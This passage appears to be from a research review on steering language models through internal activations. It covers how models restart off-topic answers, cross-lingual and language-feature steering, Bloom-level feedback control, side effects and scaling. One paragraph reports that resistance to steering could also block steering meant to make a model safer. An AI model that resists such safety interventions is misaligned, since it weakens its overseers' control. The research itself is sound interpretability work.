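None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of steered responses and improved their answers in fewer than 1%.

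A 3.8% recovery rate is a minor obstacle for someone who wants to control the topic. Even with the instruction, more than five out of six responses did not recover in this way. The instruction made the model more likely to turn back afterwards, but it did not stop the feature from pushing the answer off topic, since the first attempt's score stayed about the same. These figures count only explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", so the total recovery rate could be higher if some responses returned to the question without saying so.

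McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model has to detect the steering itself in order to restart. They copied the beginnings of off-topic responses into the unsteered model and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, so off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, and the model needs no special ability to monitor its activations. Steering makes restarts less likely and less successful. The model restarted in 2% to 3% of the matching steered runs, and about half of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 95% without steering.

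They also examined why the model could stay on topic after a restart although the feature was still active. For 447 responses that had recovered, they compared three kinds of text produced at the same steering strength:

- new text with nothing before it, which scored 8.7 for relevance
- new text after a passage that was already on topic, which scored 30.4
- the text that had followed the model's own correction, which scored 54.5.

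A relevant passage made the steering much less effective, which is direct evidence that a feature's effect depends on the preceding text. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the further rise from 30.4 to 54.5 to something beyond an ordinary on-topic passage, such as the wording of the correction or internal mechanisms that it activates. But some of the rise may come from selection, because they chose the 447 responses in which the correction improved the answer and did not filter the new continuations this way.

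The activity of the 26 features in the table differed between answers that matched the request and answers that did not. Setting these features to zero reduced recoveries by about a quarter, while zeroing comparable random features caused no reduction. The 26 features seem to contribute to restarts, though most restarts happen without them.

When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on written examples of self-correction, it restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They note that resistance to steering could protect a model from hostile changes to its activations, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer.

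### From one language to another

Topic steering can carry over to other languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made contrast vectors for 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They tested each vector on short prompts that could continue in several ways, such as "They adopted a", which could lead to "animal" or "daughter". Steering counted as a success if the sentence contained the target word and did not become repetitive or nonsensical.

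English vectors generally worked best, even for sentences in other languages. For example, an English vector was usually better than a German one at steering a German sentence towards animals. This is unexpected if the models represent topics independently of language, because the language of the vector should then make little difference. It is also unexpected if they represent topics separately in each language, because German vectors should then work best in German.

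Schut and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models choose the important words in a form close to English and translate them in later layers. They used the logit lens to look for English words in the middle of the network while the model wrote in another language. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote the French word "eau", for example, "water" appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma-2-27b, which was trained mainly on English, but for only 41% of the words from Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for words like "the" and "and".

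Another possible explanation for the steering result is that these models were trained on far more English than Dutch or Mandarin. Their English activations may therefore give a cleaner estimate of a topic, even if the models' representation of the topic isn't tied to any language. Under either explanation, English examples may work better for steering in a less common language. A learned topic feature could behave the same way, but Schut and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders only as a method for future work.

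Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, did use learned features, but to control the output language rather than the topic. They looked for features active in every one of 100 sentences in a language. Most of these responded to things like punctuation and spaces rather than to the language. To remove them, Wong and colleagues ran the model on random token sequences and discarded any feature that was always active there too. This typically left fewer than five features per language.

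Without this filter, the share of outputs in the right language fell to about one-eighteenth, even after Wong and colleagues readjusted the other settings. Tamkin and colleagues checked their topic codes by hand. A similar filter, with texts on other subjects in place of the random sequences, could make that check less dependent on judgement.

Wong and colleagues added the remaining features' directions, weighted by their usual activity, in three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest feature alone worked nearly as well as the full set. In one task, the model had to translate an English sentence without being told the target language. In the other, it had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in the target language. The table shows averages over the three models. The translation score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied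 by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Method | Translation, 12 languages | Answers, 5 languages |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| target language named in the prompt | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| difference-in-means | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| language features | 21.8 | 19.4 |

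The features worked on both tasks, although Wong and colleagues had made the vectors for the second task from translation data. The prompt did best on translation and worst on answers. With a long English passage to read, the models almost always answered in English despite the instruction. This result may understate how well prompting can work, because the prompt named the language only once, before the passage, and a reminder afterward could have worked better.

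Features have a small advantage over difference-in-means, though on the second task difference-in-means did better in one of the three models. The clearer benefit of features is that they require examples in only one language, whereas the difference-in-means method in this comparison used translated pairs of sentences.

Wong and colleagues also removed the two strongest features for a given language from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. This made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages, so the model uses these features. Removing the English features, however, changed almost nothing. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is so entangled with general concepts that no small set of features represents it, which fits the findings of Schut and colleagues.

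### From topic to other attributes

A language, like a topic, persists through a whole text and has a distinctive vocabulary. The intellectual level of a comment is less tied to particular words. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) tried to control this level in feedback on students' C++ programs. They used Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale with six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Feedback at the lowest level might ask the student to recall what a loop does, and feedback at the highest might ask them to design a new program.

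They did not steer with a single feature. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention heads' queries, which determine what each token looks up in the earlier text, and calculated the average feature values for each of the six levels. To steer, they start from the features of the model's own first answer and change many of them together, in small steps that increase

P(target) = exp(−d_target) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d₆))

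Here each d is the squared distance from the current feature values to the average for one level. P approaches 1 as the features get closer to the target level than to the other five. Because the steps depend on the starting point, the change differs for each answer.

Two language models then classified each answer by level. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o placed at the intended level. The "anchored" version adds a penalty for moving far from the original features.

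| Intended level | Contrast vector | Optimised features | Optimised features, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 9.7% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Understand | 21.5% | 28.9% | 4.5% |
| Apply | 1.6% | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| Analyse | 46.4% | 31.0% | 16.3% |
| Evaluate | 45.6% | 54.7% | 80.2% |
| Create | 8.3% | 18.4% | 3.3% |
| Average | 22.2% | 25.4% | 18.3% |

The optimised features have the highest average hit rate, as Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas emphasise, but at 25.4% it is only about nine percentage points better than no control at all. If a method ignored the target and always produced the same mixture of levels, its hit rate for each level would equal that level's share of the mixture, so the six rates would add up to 100% and average 16.7%.

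Steering appears most successful at the "evaluate" level, but the unsteered model already has a strong tendency to write at that level. The effect of this tendency is especially clear in the anchored version, where the features had to stay close to their starting values. That version wrote mostly at the "evaluate" level, so its 80.2% mainly shows that it failed to steer.

The results were similar when Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the method to control planning. The model had to find a path through a small maze described in text, and the target was the shortest path, the longest or the one that best avoided walls. An answer counted only if the path was valid and met the target. With steering, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 55.5% of cases for short paths, 15.2% for safe ones and 8.4% for long ones. With examples in the prompt instead, it succeeded in 29.3%, 3.7% and 3.2%.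 The model tended to produce short paths even without steering, which may explain why it did best on them. The difficulty of the tasks could also contribute, since finding the longest path is a much harder problem.

The feedback experiment provides some evidence that steering carries over to new subjects. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas divided their data by programming concept, so the test questions covered concepts absent from the training data. But they did not report how much better the method works on familiar concepts.

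### Effects outside the target

Steering can change more than researchers intend, even when it achieves its aim. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas measured the total change on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. They scored the answers by multiplying the share that were true by the share that were informative.

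| Method, on Qwen | Score | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0.675 | – |
| contrast vector | 0.691 | 0.107 |
| optimised queries | 0.741 | 0.002 |

The optimised change improved the answers more while altering the probabilities about 45 times less. The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger effect on the target therefore does not always bring larger side effects, and a method that adapts to each input may avoid many of them. This version of the method changed the queries directly, without an autoencoder, so the result is not evidence that learned features reduce side effects.

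In a separate maze test of learned features, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered towards one kind of path and measured how far the internal state moved relative to the other two kinds. Without the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder caused more of this unwanted movement, up to 4.9 times as much. Sparse features may therefore allow more selective changes, but the test measured distances inside the network, not effects on the text.

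A low divergence isn't always desirable in topic control, because a model steered to write about dragons instead of apples must change many of its predictions. Requests unrelated to the topic, such as arithmetic, give a clearer measure of side effects.

### Does model size matter?

The largest codebook model had 410 million parameters. Later researchers have used much larger models, but not always with learned units.

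| What varied | What the researchers steered with | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| prompts for multiple-choice questions | contrast vectors | Qwen-1.5-14b |
| requests unrelated to the feature | single features | Llama-3.3-70B |
| output language, for a given topic | contrast vectors | Mixtral-8x22B |
| tasks, for a given output language | one or a few features | Llama 3.1 8B |
| level of feedback | many features, optimised together | Phi-3-Mini |

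The 70-billion-parameter Llama is the largest of these models steered with learned features, but McKenzie and colleagues scored how well it kept to the request and did not report how often the feature's topic appeared. Claude 3 Sonnet, used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, may be larger, but Anthropic has not published its size, and a demonstration does not give a success rate. The table includes no models from 2026.

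It is unclear whether steering becomes less reliable as models grow. Only the largest of the five models McKenzie and colleagues tested recovered from steering at a substantial rate, and they cite earlier research in which contrast vectors had less effect on larger models. But their models also differed in architecture and training, so they say they cannot isolate the effect of size. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both a 7-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the behaviour being steered seems to matter more than the model at these sizes.

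### Why the same steering succeeds on some inputs and fails on others

The best-supported explanation for why steering works better on some inputs than others is that the input already favours or opposes the target. Tan and colleagues tested this for contrast vectors by adding instructions, and McKenzie and colleagues tested it for single features by telling the model to get back on track. McKenzie and colleagues also found that relevant passages weakened steering without any instruction. The results of the feedback experiment are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because the six levels differ in difficulty as well as in how often the model writes at them.

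Researchers could test whether steering with a topic code works across inputs by writing openings that lead towards the topic, away from it or in neither direction, and reporting how often the topic appears with and without steering for each group.

A unit may also cover only part of a concept. A football feature that represents American football might work in a text about Texas and fail in one about Brazil. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may represent each behaviour they could not steer as several separate behaviours, but they did not test this. The measure of agreement between examples is indirect evidence, since agreement would be low for a contrast vector that averages several different concepts. Zheng and colleagues' finding that many features represent a broad topic better than a few is also consistent with this explanation, but they compared average effects and did not test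 whether missing features explain failures on particular prompts. A direct test would be to find inputs on which one feature fails, add the related features and check whether steering improves on those inputs.

A third explanation is that the autoencoder's features do not match the model being steered. An autoencoder learns its features from one version of a model, at one layer and on one collection of text. McKenzie and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Gemma models with autoencoders trained on the base models. For Llama-3.3-70B, they took features learned at layer 50 and added them at layer 33 because this gave better results. A feature's label comes from the model and layer where it was learned, and its direction may not mean the same thing in another model or layer.

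They did not test whether either mismatch affected their results. In the 70-billion-parameter model, contrast vectors made from Wikipedia text produced a similar recovery rate (3.6%), so at least the restarts do not depend on an autoencoder's features. A mismatch also cannot explain every failure, because Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas trained their autoencoders on the same fine-tuned model they steered and still had little success with most levels of feedback.

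Codebooks are trained together with the network, which avoids one kind of mismatch, but they still depend on the training data. The larger model's codes come from a network fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and the prompts used to test them resemble those articles. To isolate the effect of the dictionary, researchers could train two autoencoders at the same layer, one on the original model and one on its instruction-following version, then steer the instruction-following model with matching features from each. Repeating this with different training texts would show how much the data matters.
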